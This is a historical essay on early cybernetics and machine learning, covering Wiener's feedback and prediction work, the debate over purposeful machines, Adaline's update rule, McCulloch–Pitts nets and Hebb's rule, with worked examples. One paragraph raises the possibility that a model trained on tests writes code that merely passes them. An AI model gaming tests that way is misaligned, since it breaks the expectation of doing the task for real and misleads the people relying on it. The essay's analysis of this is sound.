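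Wiener (1950) distinguished simple feedback from learning in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book that he revised in 1954. He writes that a system has the simple feedback of control engineers if it uses its past results only as numbers for correcting itself, but that the process may well be called learning if the results can change "the general method and pattern of performance". An animal in a maze, for example, has to register whether its whole plan for getting through has worked, and change the plan if it hasn't. Wiener calls this a feedback "of policies and not of simple actions".

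One of his examples was telephone equipment that the Philips company in the Netherlands had already built. It recorded past calls and gave better service to frequently called numbers, whereas ordinary exchanges gave the same service to a number that a customer called several times a day and to one the customer had never called. His other example was a self-adjusting flight predictor for an anti-aircraft gun, which as far as he knew nobody had yet built.

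The blog post *Wiener on control versus learning* (2010) calls Wiener's distinction strange, and its wording does cause trouble today. A neural network's general method consists of numbers, so we cannot separate learning from control by asking whether feedback changes numbers or something else. How long the change lasts is a better test. A machine learns when experience changes numbers that carry over to the next task, such as k or a weight, rather than numbers that belong only to the current task, such as the torpedo's present heading.

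The feedback loop needs only a small addition to pass this test. The machine with k = 2.5, which swings wider at every step, could have a rule that halves k whenever the error has grown. The error goes from 10 to −15, the rule cuts k to 1.25, and the next errors are 3.75 and about −0.9. If the machine starts again at an error of 10, the error now goes to −2.5 and then about 0.6, because k is still 1.25. This is a very crude learning rule. Ashby's adaptive machines relied on a second loop of this general kind, but the 1943 paper contains no such loop.

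### Does a trained network have a goal?

If gradient descent is negative feedback, then training has a purpose by the 1943 definition. Whether the finished network has one too depends on how good the definition is. In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed an attack on the definition by the philosopher Richard Taylor of Brown University, a reply by two of its three authors, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

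Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the definitions were far too broad. Behavior covered any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object behaves whenever things move around it. The "correlation" that an object reaches with its goal was never defined. Nahas reports two of Taylor's examples of things that would count as purposeful under the definitions. A roulette wheel acquires a final condition, and therefore a purpose, if someone adds a weight to it. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve had a goal, because it reached a definite correlation in time with an event.

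Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the paper. They kept the approach and accepted some of its odd results. According to Nahas, they changed the classification to include passive purposeful behavior, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. They insisted that an observer must be able to recognize purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying or guessing at what is inside the object. They cared about whether the concept was useful in science and left aside whether a torpedo really wants anything.

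By the 1943 definition, whether a trained network uses feedback depends on how people use it. An image classifier computes a label from a picture in one pass and receives no signal from the goal along the way, so it resembles the striking snake. A language model connected to a computer can write a program, run the tests, read the failures and rewrite the program until the tests pass. The number of failing tests is a margin of error, and it controls what the model writes next. This arrangement meets the definition as well as the torpedo does, but the same model with the same weights would not meet it if it wrote the program once and stopped.

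The definition also separates the goal of training from any goal of the network. During training, the loss controls the weights. This loop ends with training, and the finished network usually receives no loss. Someone who says that a chatbot is trying to minimize its prediction error attributes the training loop's goal to the finished network.

Taylor's roulette wheel illustrates how little we learn from calling a system "goal-directed". A model weight settling at the bottom of a loss curve is much like a wheel settling with its heavy side down. If both have goals, then "goal-directed" means that a system tends towards some state and returns to it after a push. Knowing this is useful for prediction, but it gives no reason to expect the planning, or the preference for one outcome over another, that people usually have in mind when they worry or boast about a machine with goals.

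Nahas describes a more serious objection of Taylor's, that the definition seems to leave out some real purposes. The knights who searched for the Holy Grail had a goal, but no Grail existed to send them signals, so there was no margin of error between them and it. The same problem arises when someone asks a language model to find a bug in a program that has none. The model may search for hours, and it seems natural to call the search goal-directed, but the goal can't be an object in the model's surroundings. It would have to be something inside the model that stands for the bug, as the knights had an idea of the Grail. But Rosenblueth and Wiener had ruled out using inner workings to identify purpose.

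Even when a machine has a goal, its behavior may not show what the goal is. Taylor argued that a torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship and not the ship itself. If the torpedo steers by the sound of the propellers, on most runs nobody can tell whether it is following the ship or the noise, because they are in the same place. A model trained to write programs that pass tests raises the same doubt, since a working program and one that merely passes can look alike. Here the insistence in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" on judging purpose by observable behavior holds up fairly well. An engineer can tow a noisemaker away from the ship and see which one the torpedo follows, or write tests that a broken program would pass. Each trial rules out some candidate goals, though no number of trials can rule out all of them.

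The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different complaint, which Nahas shares. Jonas thought the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, and a low loss is something engineers want. Perry had already looked for the difference in learning. He argued that a thermostat's response restores the temperature but doesn't occur in order to do so. An animal that learns by trying has picked its action because the action worked, so we can call the action a means to an end. Training gives a network some of this history, which the torpedo lacks, since the updates favor weights that lower the loss. But Perry also thought that a drive in the animal keeps it trying and defines what counts as success. In training, engineers define success by choosing the loss.

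## Wiener's predictor: fitting coefficients to past data

During the war Wiener had to choose a loss function himself, for a machine that aimed guns. In September 1940 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his help (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). He set out to predict where a bomber would be when a shell reached it, about twenty seconds after firing in his trials.

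The simplest prediction extends the plane's present course in a straight line. Wiener thought this had much to recommend it, since a pilot who flies straight spends the least time under fire. Once the first shell bursts, the pilot will probably swerve, but his choice of path is limited. A very sharp turn would make him black out or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. So Wiener expected the track to contain some pattern beyond a straight line.

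Wiener's first design was a circuit that approximated perfect prediction. He tried it on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer at MIT, and it worked well while the target held a straight course. When the target turned, the output overshot enormously. Any change that made the circuit more accurate on the straight stretches made it worse at the turns. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that no circuit could be best for every track. The rougher the tracks, the less sensitive the predictor should be, so the right choice depends on the statistics of the tracks.

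### Choosing the coefficients

Wiener therefore treated the track as a random series, one of many that the same kinds of pilots and planes could have produced, and assumed that its averages stay the same over time. His forecast was a least-squares predictor, a weighted sum of past values with the weights, or coefficients, chosen to minimize the average squared error. The coefficients can be calculated from the correlations of the series alone, which measure how closely values a certain time apart are related.

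Suppose a reading arrives every second, and the readings have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The correlation at lag 1 is then the average product of readings one second apart. Suppose this is 0.8, and the correlation at lag 2, for readings two seconds apart, is 0.5. The correlation at lag 0 is the average square, which is 1.

A one-term predictor multiplies the latest reading by a coefficient a. Its average squared error is 1 − 1.6a + a², which is lowest at a = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. A two-term predictor also uses the reading before that:

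forecast = a × latest + b × previous

average squared error = 1 + a² + b² − 1.6a − b + 1.6ab

At the lowest point the slope is zero with respect to both a and b. This gives two equations:

a + 0.8b = 0.8

0.8a + b = 0.5

Putting b = 0.5 − 0.8a into the first equation gives 0.36a = 0.4, so a is about 1.11 and b is about −0.39. The error is about 0.31. Other forecasts from the same readings do worse:

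| Forecast | a | b | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, the average | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Straight line through the last two readings | 2 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Same as the latest reading | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Best one-term predictor | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Best two-term predictor | 1.11 | −0.39 | 0.31 |

The negative b makes the forecast follow part of the last change, because 1.11 × latest − 0.39 × previous is the same as 0.72 × latest + 0.39 × (latest − previous). The formula moves the latest reading toward the average, then adds about two fifths of the last change. The straight line adds the whole of the last change to the latest reading, but this series turns too often for that to work. If the last two readings were 1 and then 2, the straight line would give 3 and the fitted formula about 1.83.

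Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they reach, because no choice of coefficients can supply information that the past readings lack. Two seconds ahead, the best coefficient for the latest reading alone is 0.5, and the error is 0.75.

Wiener mostly worked with continuous signals that extend infinitely far into the past, for which the simultaneous equations become an integral equation that is much harder to solve. He wrote up the theory in a secret monograph in early 1942. Its readers called it the "Yellow Peril" because of its yellow cover and difficult mathematics, according to *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering up to 1945.

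The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published a method for sequences in 1941. Wiener acknowledged that this method was essentially the same as his and somewhat earlier, and said he had learned of it only when his monograph was well underway. More than a century before, Legendre and Gauss had minimized squared error over a particular set of observations. Wiener and Kolmogorov minimized its average over everything a random process might produce. When the correlations are estimated from a long record, however, their equations are practically those of ordinary least squares.

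Wiener added a way to use this for signals and machines. He used the same method to find the best circuit for removing noise from a message. He thought engineering design had been an art until then, and that he and Bigelow had made part of it a science by writing down one quantity and finding the design that minimizes it.

### How the predictor did in the war

The National Defense Research Committee, the government body for weapons research, gave Wiener a contract in December 1940. Bigelow built a rig to imitate a plane's track. An operator had to chase a moving spot of light on the wall with a second spot. The control gave misleading sensations and set the second spot's speed instead of its position. The task was deliberately too hard, so the operator's errors wandered like a plane in rough air. A circuit predicted those errors using constants based on correlations from earlier runs. Mindell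 reports that committee members tried the device in July 1942. One of them, George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who ran the fire-control section, wasn't sure whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, described a test on two recorded flights, numbers 303 and 304, from the Army's anti-aircraft board at Camp Davis, North Carolina. He took the plane's position on flight 303 once a second, calculated the correlations, and solved for the weights of a predictor that used the last ten seconds to forecast twenty seconds ahead. He compared it with the "memory-point" method, which draws a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds ago through its position now. A forecast within 40 yards counted as a hit. He then used the same weights on flight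 304.

| Flight | Hits, fitted predictor | Hits, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 303, which supplied the weights | 43 | 41 |
| 304, a new flight | 48 | 53 |

The fitted predictor was closer to the plane 67% of the time on flight 303, but the straight-line prediction was closer 57% of the time on flight 304. Machine-learning engineers now call this testing on held-out data, and it is standard because a formula can fit its own data well and still fail on new data. For the same reason, Wiener wrote that a prediction method must be "transferable to other courses" to be justified.

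He tried again with statistics from both flights together and reported the result in a letter of January 1943. The fitted predictor scored 72 hits and the ten-second straight line 77. He added that it was easy to find a statistical method that slightly improved the score on either flight separately, but not on both. Today we would call this overfitting. Wiener thought a sound design would need records of tens of flights and probably hundreds. Calculating the correlations was the most laborious part of the work, but faster calculation would not have solved the shortage of data.

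Squared error was also a poor measure of what the gunners wanted. A shell that bursts 100 yards from a plane is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but squared error penalizes the second far more. It also falls when a forecast that was already close enough to hit gets slightly better. On flight 303, a few very bad early forecasts dominated the fit. Wiener knew this but used squared error because he had found no manageable way to minimize the number of misses. People who train models today have a similar problem when they can only minimize a stand-in for what they want.

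Wiener concluded that his method gave no practical improvement over straight-line prediction at this range. He thought the main reason was that a plane has a considerable chance of changing its flight pattern in twenty seconds. An article in The New York Review of Books gives a more flattering account, in which the Army couldn't wait for Wiener's hardware and chose a less sophisticated system from Bell Laboratories. Haste may have mattered, but going by Wiener's figures, the Army would have gained little by waiting.

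The Bell system, the M-9, assumed that a plane stays at the same height, and it worked best against targets that flew straight and level. Bomber pilots soon learned to avoid doing so. In the summer of 1944, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, which had no pilot to take evasive action. Mindell writes that guns using the M-9, a new radar, and shells that exploded when they detected a target nearby shot down 1,286 V-1s between July 17 and August 31.

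### Was the predictor a learning machine?

Wiener's 1942 report doesn't describe a mechanism for the predictor's circuit to reset its own constants. In the Camp Davis trials, people calculated the weights from a finished record, and the weights then stayed the same for the whole flight. Wiener still treated the predictor as an early learning machine in 1961, and Mindell compares it to a one-dimensional neural network that learned about the world as it gathered data.

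In the 1961 preface, Wiener refers readers to the first chapter of *Cybernetics* for the idea. Near the end of that chapter, he writes that past data can change an automaton's "very rules of operation" while it runs, which he calls "not unlike the process of learning". But the machines he then names include thermostats, which always follow the same rule, as well as automatic ship-steering systems and target-seeking missiles.

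His chapter on time series offers better support. It includes a theorem that, for a suitable series, the past of a single example almost always determines all the statistics. A machine with a long enough record of flights would therefore have the data to set its own coefficients. But the theorem assumes an infinite past, and Wiener left finite records to future work on sampling. When he discusses the machines themselves, he writes that the ingenuity has been "built into them in advance", and he gives anti-aircraft gun pointers as an example.

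The 1948 book does describe a machine that adjusts itself. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel small, quick turns to feel how slippery the surface is, then steers accordingly. Wiener suggested that a machine could do the same by adding a weak, rapid test signal to its input, measuring the response, and changing its settings to suit. A gun turret could use this to allow for grease that stiffens in the cold. He called it "informative feedback" and treated it as a kind of control. The designer decides beforehand which setting goes with each response, and the machine never improves on those choices.

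The 1961 claim therefore fits the method better than the machine. Wiener had a learning rule by 1942, because his explicit procedure of calculating correlations and solving for the coefficients sets a machine's weights from experience. But people did the calculations, and as late as 1950 he knew of nobody who had built a predictor that did them itself.

### Filters that design themselves

Dennis Gabor proposed having the machine do that work. Gabor (1954) began with signals that contain no frequencies above some limit. Discrete samples capture such a signal completely, so designing the best linear filter means solving simultaneous equations like the pair above. A nonlinear filter, whose output also depends on squares and products of past values, still leads to simultaneous equations, but their number grows very rapidly. A filter that uses every product of up to three past values has 286 coefficients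 with ten past values and 176,851 with a hundred.

Gabor's answer was a "learning filter" that automatically optimizes its own adjustments during a training period before use. He thought that with a different training program it might learn to recognize particular signals, perhaps including some speech sounds. By 1961 he and his colleagues W. P. L. Wilby and R. Woodcock had built a filter that improved itself by learning and could also work as a predictor or imitate another device.

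Wiener's scheme with black and white boxes, from the same years, uses a different shortcut. It avoids simultaneous equations by choosing the input. Coin flips can stand in for his random noise. Let x and y be the last two flips, each either 1 or −1, and take three white boxes with outputs x, y and x × y. Suppose the black box gives 3x + 2xy, which the engineer doesn't know. The engineer multiplies the black box's output by the output of each white box and averages over the four equally likely cases:

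| x | y | Black box | Black box × x | Black box × y | Black box × xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The averages are the coefficients. Each coefficient can be found separately because the product of the outputs of any two different white boxes averages to zero. In the prediction example, a and b appeared in both equations because neighboring readings had a correlation of 0.8.

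Liu (2023), in *Cybernetic Artificial Intelligence*, explains how Wiener extended this to continuous signals. A bank of ordinary electrical filters summarizes the noise's past as a list of numbers, and other circuits combine these numbers into polynomials, which serve as the white boxes. The engineer can run the noise once for a long time instead of many times, because the average over time equals the average over all possible inputs. Liu thinks a real version would suffer from the usual problems of analog computers, such as accumulating errors.

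White noise can also be a poor test input. Liu quotes McCulloch's story from the winter of 1943–44, in which someone asked a group of scientists how they would examine a captured German device of unknown purpose. Wiener suggested feeding it white noise. According to McCulloch, von Neumann knew this wouldn't work, because the input has to resemble what the device responds to. For example, a box might respond only to one particular run of 40 coin flips. Random flips would produce that run about once in a trillion tries, so in almost any realistic test the white boxes would be fitted as if the black box did nothing. Gabor's approach is less prone to this problem because his statistics come from signals the machine receives in practice.

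### Nudging the coefficients after each error

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, two engineers at Stanford, found a much simpler way to adjust coefficients. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) also starts from prediction. They imagined cutting a long tape of ones and zeros into pieces and sorting the pieces into two piles by their last digit. A rule that could identify a piece's pile from its other digits alone would predict the next digit. Prediction is therefore a kind of classification, and a method that fits predictors can also learn to sort pictures.

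They wrote out the error of a two-term predictor, as above, and called its solution the discrete counterpart of Wiener's. They also described a machine that could find the solution by trial, with a "worker" that predicts and a "boss" that adjusts the worker's coefficients to reduce the error. The boss could change a coefficient slightly and measure whether the average error rises or falls, but each measurement takes many readings.

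Widrow and Hoff's rule needs neither those measurements nor the correlations, because it uses the error on a single example. For the two-term predictor:

error = next reading − (a × latest + b × previous)

The square of this error has a slope of −2 × error × latest with respect to a, and −2 × error × previous with respect to b. Moving each coefficient a small step against its slope gives the rule:

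new a = a + 2 × step size × error × latest

new b = b + 2 × step size × error × previous

To see where these nudges lead, take their average over many readings while a and b stay fixed. With the correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, the average of error × latest is 0.8 − a − 0.8b, and the average of error × previous is 0.5 − 0.8a − b. Both are zero exactly when the two equations solved earlier hold. The nudges therefore push the coefficients towards the least-squares answer and only balance out when they get there. With a step size of 0.1 and both coefficients starting at 0, the average path looks like this:

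| Updates | a | b | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1.01 | −0.29 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.10 | −0.38 | 0.31 |

The coefficient b rises at first because the previous reading usually resembles the latest one and can substitute for it. Once a has grown, the previous reading serves as a correction instead, and b turns negative. Any single run would fluctuate around this path, because one error is a noisy estimate of the average. Widrow and Hoff noted that slower adaptation is more precise, and they worked out formulas for how much accuracy a machine loses by learning quickly from few examples.

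Their machine, Adaline, was about the size of a lunch pail. It had a four-by-four grid of switches for entering simple pictures, each switch giving 1 or −1, and a weight for each switch. A seventeenth weight had a constant input of 1. The operator entered a picture, set another switch for the right answer, and read the error on a meter. He then turned a knob for each weight, changing it by one seventeenth of the error in the direction that reduced the error. Because every input is 1 or −1, each change removes one seventeenth of the error, and all seventeen remove it completely. This is the same rule with a step size of 1/34. The next picture produced some error again, and the operator repeated the adjustment until the errors stayed small.

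In one trial, Widrow and Hoff trained Adaline on six pictures of the letters T, G and F, starting with every weight at zero, and tracked the total squared error on all six as it learned. They wrote that the procedure was purely mechanical and required no thought from the operator. Unlike Turing's trainer, Adaline's operator only had to read a meter and turn knobs. Widrow and Hoff were already designing electronics to replace the operator.

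Widrow and Hoff's rule is a simple form of stochastic gradient descent, a general method that Robbins and Monro had already published. A machine could carry out the rule with one multiplication per weight. In today's networks, the last layer's weights still change in proportion to the error times the input if the loss is squared error.

### One layer of coefficients

In all of these machines, the output is a sum of coefficients multiplied by quantities that an engineer chose in advance. These quantities are past readings in Wiener's predictor, products and powers in the white boxes, and switch positions in Adaline. A white box's response to its input can be as nonlinear as its designer likes, but its output is still linear in the coefficients.

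Wiener's predictor was linear in its coefficients, which made the mathematics easy. With linear coefficients, the average squared error has no local minimum that isn't also the global minimum, so both solving equations and adjusting the coefficients in small steps lead to the best answer. Each coefficient also acts directly on the output, so the error and the input are enough to determine which way to adjust it.

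Linearity also limited what the machines could learn. Suppose an Adaline with two switches should give a positive output when exactly one switch is up, and a negative output otherwise. Its output is c + ax + by, where the knobs set a, b and c, and x and y are 1 for up and −1 for down. With one switch up, the two possible outputs are c + a − b and c − a + b. Both must be positive, and they add up to 2c, so c must be positive. With both switches up or both down, the outputs are c + a + b and c − a − b. Both must be negative, and they also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No setting of the knobs can make c both positive and negative, however long the training lasts.

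A white box that outputs x × y would solve the problem with a coefficient of −1. But somebody has to think of including it, and the number of possible products soon becomes unmanageable. Inner layers of adjustable units can form such combinations from the data, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

Widrow and Hoff knew about the limit and correctly expected networks of Adalines to overcome it, but they also wrote that such networks would present adaptation problems "of no greater difficulty" than a single one. Their rule needs an error for every unit it adjusts. The operator could read an output unit's error from the meter because he knew the right answer for that unit, but nobody had a right answer for a unit in the middle of the network.

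## Could the neural networks of 1943 learn?

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) described networks with units between the inputs and outputs seventeen years before Adaline. One of these networks can solve the two-switch problem, which no single Adaline can solve, but a person had to choose every connection in it.

### Nerve cells as logic

Physiologists had established that a nerve cell either fires a full impulse or doesn't fire at all. McCulloch and Pitts treated each impulse as a statement that is true or false, such as "the cold receptor has just fired". If a cell fires only after two others have fired, its impulse corresponds to their two statements joined by "and". Logicians already had exact rules for combining true-or-false statements, so those rules could describe a whole net of cells.

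The theory rests on five assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or doesn't.
2. It fires when a fixed number of its connections are active together, whatever it did before.
3. The only delay that matters is the one at each connection, so time moves in equal steps.
4. A single active inhibitory connection stops the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the net doesn't change.

A neuron of this kind is a threshold unit, which *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) writes in modern notation as a weighted sum compared with a threshold. In the 1943 original, a weight is the number of connections one neuron makes onto another, so it is a whole number.

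McCulloch and Pitts knew that some of these assumptions were false of real nerves, but they argued that for several of them this didn't matter. For example, if inhibition only raises a neuron's threshold instead of preventing the neuron from firing, another net with blocking inhibition gives the same results, though perhaps a few steps later. They could therefore choose whichever assumption made the logic easiest.

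McCulloch and Pitts's first theorems cover nets without loops. By Theorem I, a logical formula about the earlier firing of the input neurons can describe when each neuron in such a net fires. Theorem II is the converse, that for each formula of this type there is a net that obeys it. By Theorem III, the formulas that qualify are those that are false when all the inputs are silent. This is because a neuron in such a net cannot fire unless something excites it. For example, "A or B" qualifies, but "neither A nor B" does not.

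The proof of Theorem II is also a building method. It uses four small nets, for a delay, "or", "and", and "and not", and joins them to make any larger formula. Exclusive-or, the two-switch problem, is true when exactly one of two inputs is active, and it takes three units. Give each a threshold of two:

- C receives two connections from A and an inhibitory connection from B, so it fires for A without B.
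- D receives two connections from B and an inhibitory connection from A, so it fires for B without A.
- E receives two connections from C and two from D, so it fires if either of them has fired.

| A | B | C, one step later | D, one step later | E, two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, C and D each receive enough impulses to fire, but the inhibitory connections block both. These inner units make the right answers possible, and they are there because the designer knew beforehand what each was for.

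The paper's worked example models an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly can feel warm, while one that stays there feels cold. McCulloch and Pitts wrote this as two formulas. The unit for warmth fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The unit for cold fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They then built the net from the four basic parts. As far as I can see from the formulas alone, the net doesn't do quite what they wanted, because the warmth unit also fires once after a long cold contact ends.

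To design a net this way, someone must already know exactly when each output should be on and write that as a formula, which is not necessary when a net is trained from examples.

### Loops and Turing machines

Nets with loops can store information about past inputs. For example, a unit with a threshold of two might receive two connections from an input and two from itself. Once the input fires, the unit fires at every later step because it keeps exciting itself. Its firing shows that the input was active at some time in the past, but not when.

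McCulloch and Pitts also compared their nets with Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealized computer of 1936, which follows a finite list of rules while it reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. They claimed that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and suitable output neurons to work it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They also claimed that a net with loops but no tape can compute some of these numbers, "but no others, and not all of them".

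McCulloch and Pitts called this "easily shown" and gave no proof. People often credit them with proving that neural nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, calls this a misconception and traces it partly to McCulloch, who later described the result that way. The mathematician Stephen Kleene found the 1943 treatment of loops obscure and started again without it. In a 1956 paper, he showed that the nets are equivalent to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states.

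A net without a tape can count only up to a fixed limit. For example, a net of ten units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of firing. If it has to count flashes of light, the counts from 0 to 1,024 make 1,025 cases, so at least two of them leave the net in the same pattern, and it can't distinguish them from then on. A machine with a tape can write the number down.

None of this bears on learning, since the claims concern only what a net could compute if somebody wired it correctly.

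### What Theorem VII does with learning

The fifth assumption, that the structure of the net never changes, rules out learning. McCulloch and Pitts dealt with this in one short passage. They imagined a connection that at first cannot excite the neuron it leads to. If the neuron ever fires while that connection is active, the connection permanently becomes an ordinary one.

This is a learning rule, and it produces simple conditioning. Suppose food always makes an animal salivate and the sound of a bell doesn't. If the bell and the food occur together once, the bell's connection becomes effective, and afterwards the bell alone makes the animal salivate.

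Theorem VII is that a net with fixed connections and a loop can replace any such changeable connection. In the paper's formula, the salivation unit fires if food has just occurred, or if the bell has just sounded and the two occurred together at some earlier time. One extra unit, M, can store the fact that they occurred together. If every unit has a threshold of two, M needs one connection from the bell, one from the food and two from itself. The salivation unit needs two from the food, one from the bell and one from M.

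| Step | Bell | Food | M | Salivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each unit responds one step after its inputs. The bell at step 1 has no effect at step 2. The bell and food together at step 2 start M and cause salivation at step 3. After that, the bell alone at steps 3 and 5 causes salivation at steps 4 and 6. The wiring stays the same throughout, and the only change is that an impulse now circulates through M.

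So the logic that describes fixed nets also describes nets that learn, as long as the fixed nets can contain loops. McCulloch and Pitts needed this result because they wanted to show that logic could describe nervous activity, and learning had looked like an exception.

They didn't think that brains store memories this way, and wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". In their view, learning is a lasting change that can survive sleep, anesthesia, convulsions and coma. A circulating impulse is much more fragile, because the memory of the bell is lost if M fails to fire on a single step.

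The theorem doesn't help anyone teach a net a task, partly because it applies equally to good and bad learning rules. A similar equivalence holds today. A computer that trains a neural network has fixed circuits and stores the weights in its memory, so we can describe all of training as the activity of an unchanging machine, but that description doesn't tell us how to choose the weights.

The particular rule in the 1943 passage is also too weak for most tasks. Suppose a teacher tries to teach exclusive-or to a unit E that has changeable connections from A and B. The teacher uses a third input to make E fire whenever it should. When the teacher presents A alone and makes E fire, A's connections become effective. The same happens with B. The teacher then presents A and B together and leaves E alone, because E should not fire. E fires anyway. It has learned "or", and it can't unlearn it, because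 the rule only ever adds excitation, whether or not E's response was correct.

The rule would work if C and D were already in place and only their connections to E could change. But then the designer would have done the difficult part, as an engineer does by thinking to include the right white box.

Piccinini notes that Pitts also published a general theory of learning and conditioning in 1943, the same year as his theory of nets. It described mathematically how each trial changes an animal's response, but it did not include neurons. Pitts did not combine the two theories into a method for training a net.

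### Hebb's rule

Six years later the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar rule, but with gradual changes. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he suggested that when one nerve cell repeatedly or persistently helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the slogan people now use for this, that neurons wire together if they fire together.

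Under the 1943 rule, a single coincidence switches a connection fully on, whereas under Hebb's rule repeated coincidences strengthen it gradually. The idea that learning changes the connections between neurons is older than both rules. Piccinini traces it to speculation in the late nineteenth century and adds that nobody observed such changes in the laboratory until the 1950s.

Hebb stated the rule in words. Researchers now usually write it as:

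change in weight = step size × input × output

The earlier example of the bell and the food can be worked through with a unit whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs. The food starts with a weight of 1 and the bell with a weight of 0. The step size is 0.1, and each input is 1 when present. On the first pairing the output is 1, so each weight rises by 0.1. On the second the output is 1.2, so each weight rises by 0.12.

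| Pairings so far | Food weight | Bell weight | Output to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 2.60 | 6.19 |
| 50 | 4,551 | 4,550 | 9,100 |

The unit learns. After ten pairings, the bell alone gives an output of 2.60, more than food gave at the start. But the weights never stop growing, because a larger output causes a larger weight change, which increases the output further. Each pairing multiplies the output by 1.2. In the feedback equation from earlier, with a goal of zero, this is a correction strength k of −0.2, so the loop drives the output away from the goal. If the unit can only fire or stay silent, the output can't grow, but the weights still rise by 0.1 per pairing. Eventually every input that is ever active along with the unit can set it off.

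Widrow and Hoff's rule uses the error where Hebb's rule uses the output. This substitution makes Widrow and Hoff's rule a form of negative feedback, whereas Hebb's rule on its own is positive feedback.

Later researchers stabilized Hebb's rule by limiting the weights, letting them decay, or keeping their total constant. For example, if we divide both weights by their sum after every pairing, the weights after ten pairings are about 0.58 for food and 0.42 for the bell, and they approach 0.5 each. This stops the weights from growing without limit but doesn't measure error. The rule still strengthens whatever response the unit happens to give, including a wrong one, unless a teacher forces the right one. It is good at finding which inputs occur together, which is useful but different from learning a task.

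### Recognizing a shape wherever it appears

Pitts and McCulloch's next major paper, *How We Know Universals* (1947), came closer to modern practice, though not in learning. They proposed two mechanisms by which nerves could recognize a form despite changes, such as a square that has moved or grown, or a tune played in another key.

The first method averages the result of a test over all the changed versions of a pattern. For example, five light-sensitive cells might form a ring, with a pattern that can appear anywhere on it. One simple test multiplies the value of cell 1 by the value of cell 2, which gives 1 only if both are lit. The method shifts the pattern through all five positions, applies the test at each one, and averages the results.

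| Pattern | Test results over the five shifts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 0 | one 1, four 0s | 0.2 |
| 0 0 1 1 0 | one 1, four 0s | 0.2 |
| 1 0 1 0 0 | five 0s | 0 |

The first two patterns are the same pair of neighbors in different places. They get the same score because shifting a pattern beforehand only changes the order of the five results. The third pattern has a gap between its lit cells and gets a different score. This difference depends on the choice of test. If the test were just the value of cell 1, all three patterns would score 0.4. Pitts and McCulloch applied the method to chords at any pitch and shapes of any size. They thought scanning, in which the brain runs through the versions in turn, might play an important part.

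The second mechanism first converts the input to a standard version. For example, the eye can turn until a shape is in the center of view, so the brain needs to recognize it only there.

The averaging method closely resembles part of a convolutional network, a common design for recognizing images. Such a network applies one small set of weights at every position in a picture. A step called pooling then takes the average or maximum of the results across positions. When pooling averages over the whole picture, the calculation is the same as the one in the table, except that the test is learned rather than chosen.

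Pooling in a convolutional network, however, usually covers only a few neighboring positions, so it tolerates small shifts but not large ones. Standard convolutional networks also repeat their weights across positions but not across sizes or rotations, so they must learn to handle changes in size and rotation from examples. The largest difference is that a convolutional network gets its tests from gradient descent, whereas Pitts and McCulloch offered ways to build a net that ignores position or size. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, quotes the paper's stated aim as "general methods for designing nervous nets".

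Even so, the engineers who design a convolutional network also decide before training that position shouldn't matter much. On this one point the 1947 paper is a precedent, since it contains the idea of building a known symmetry into a network.

### Did Wiener's program inspire the 1943 neuron?

Buchanan and colleagues write that McCulloch and Pitts formalized the neuron in 1943 "inspired by Wiener's Cybernetics program". The history of the collaboration makes this doubtful.

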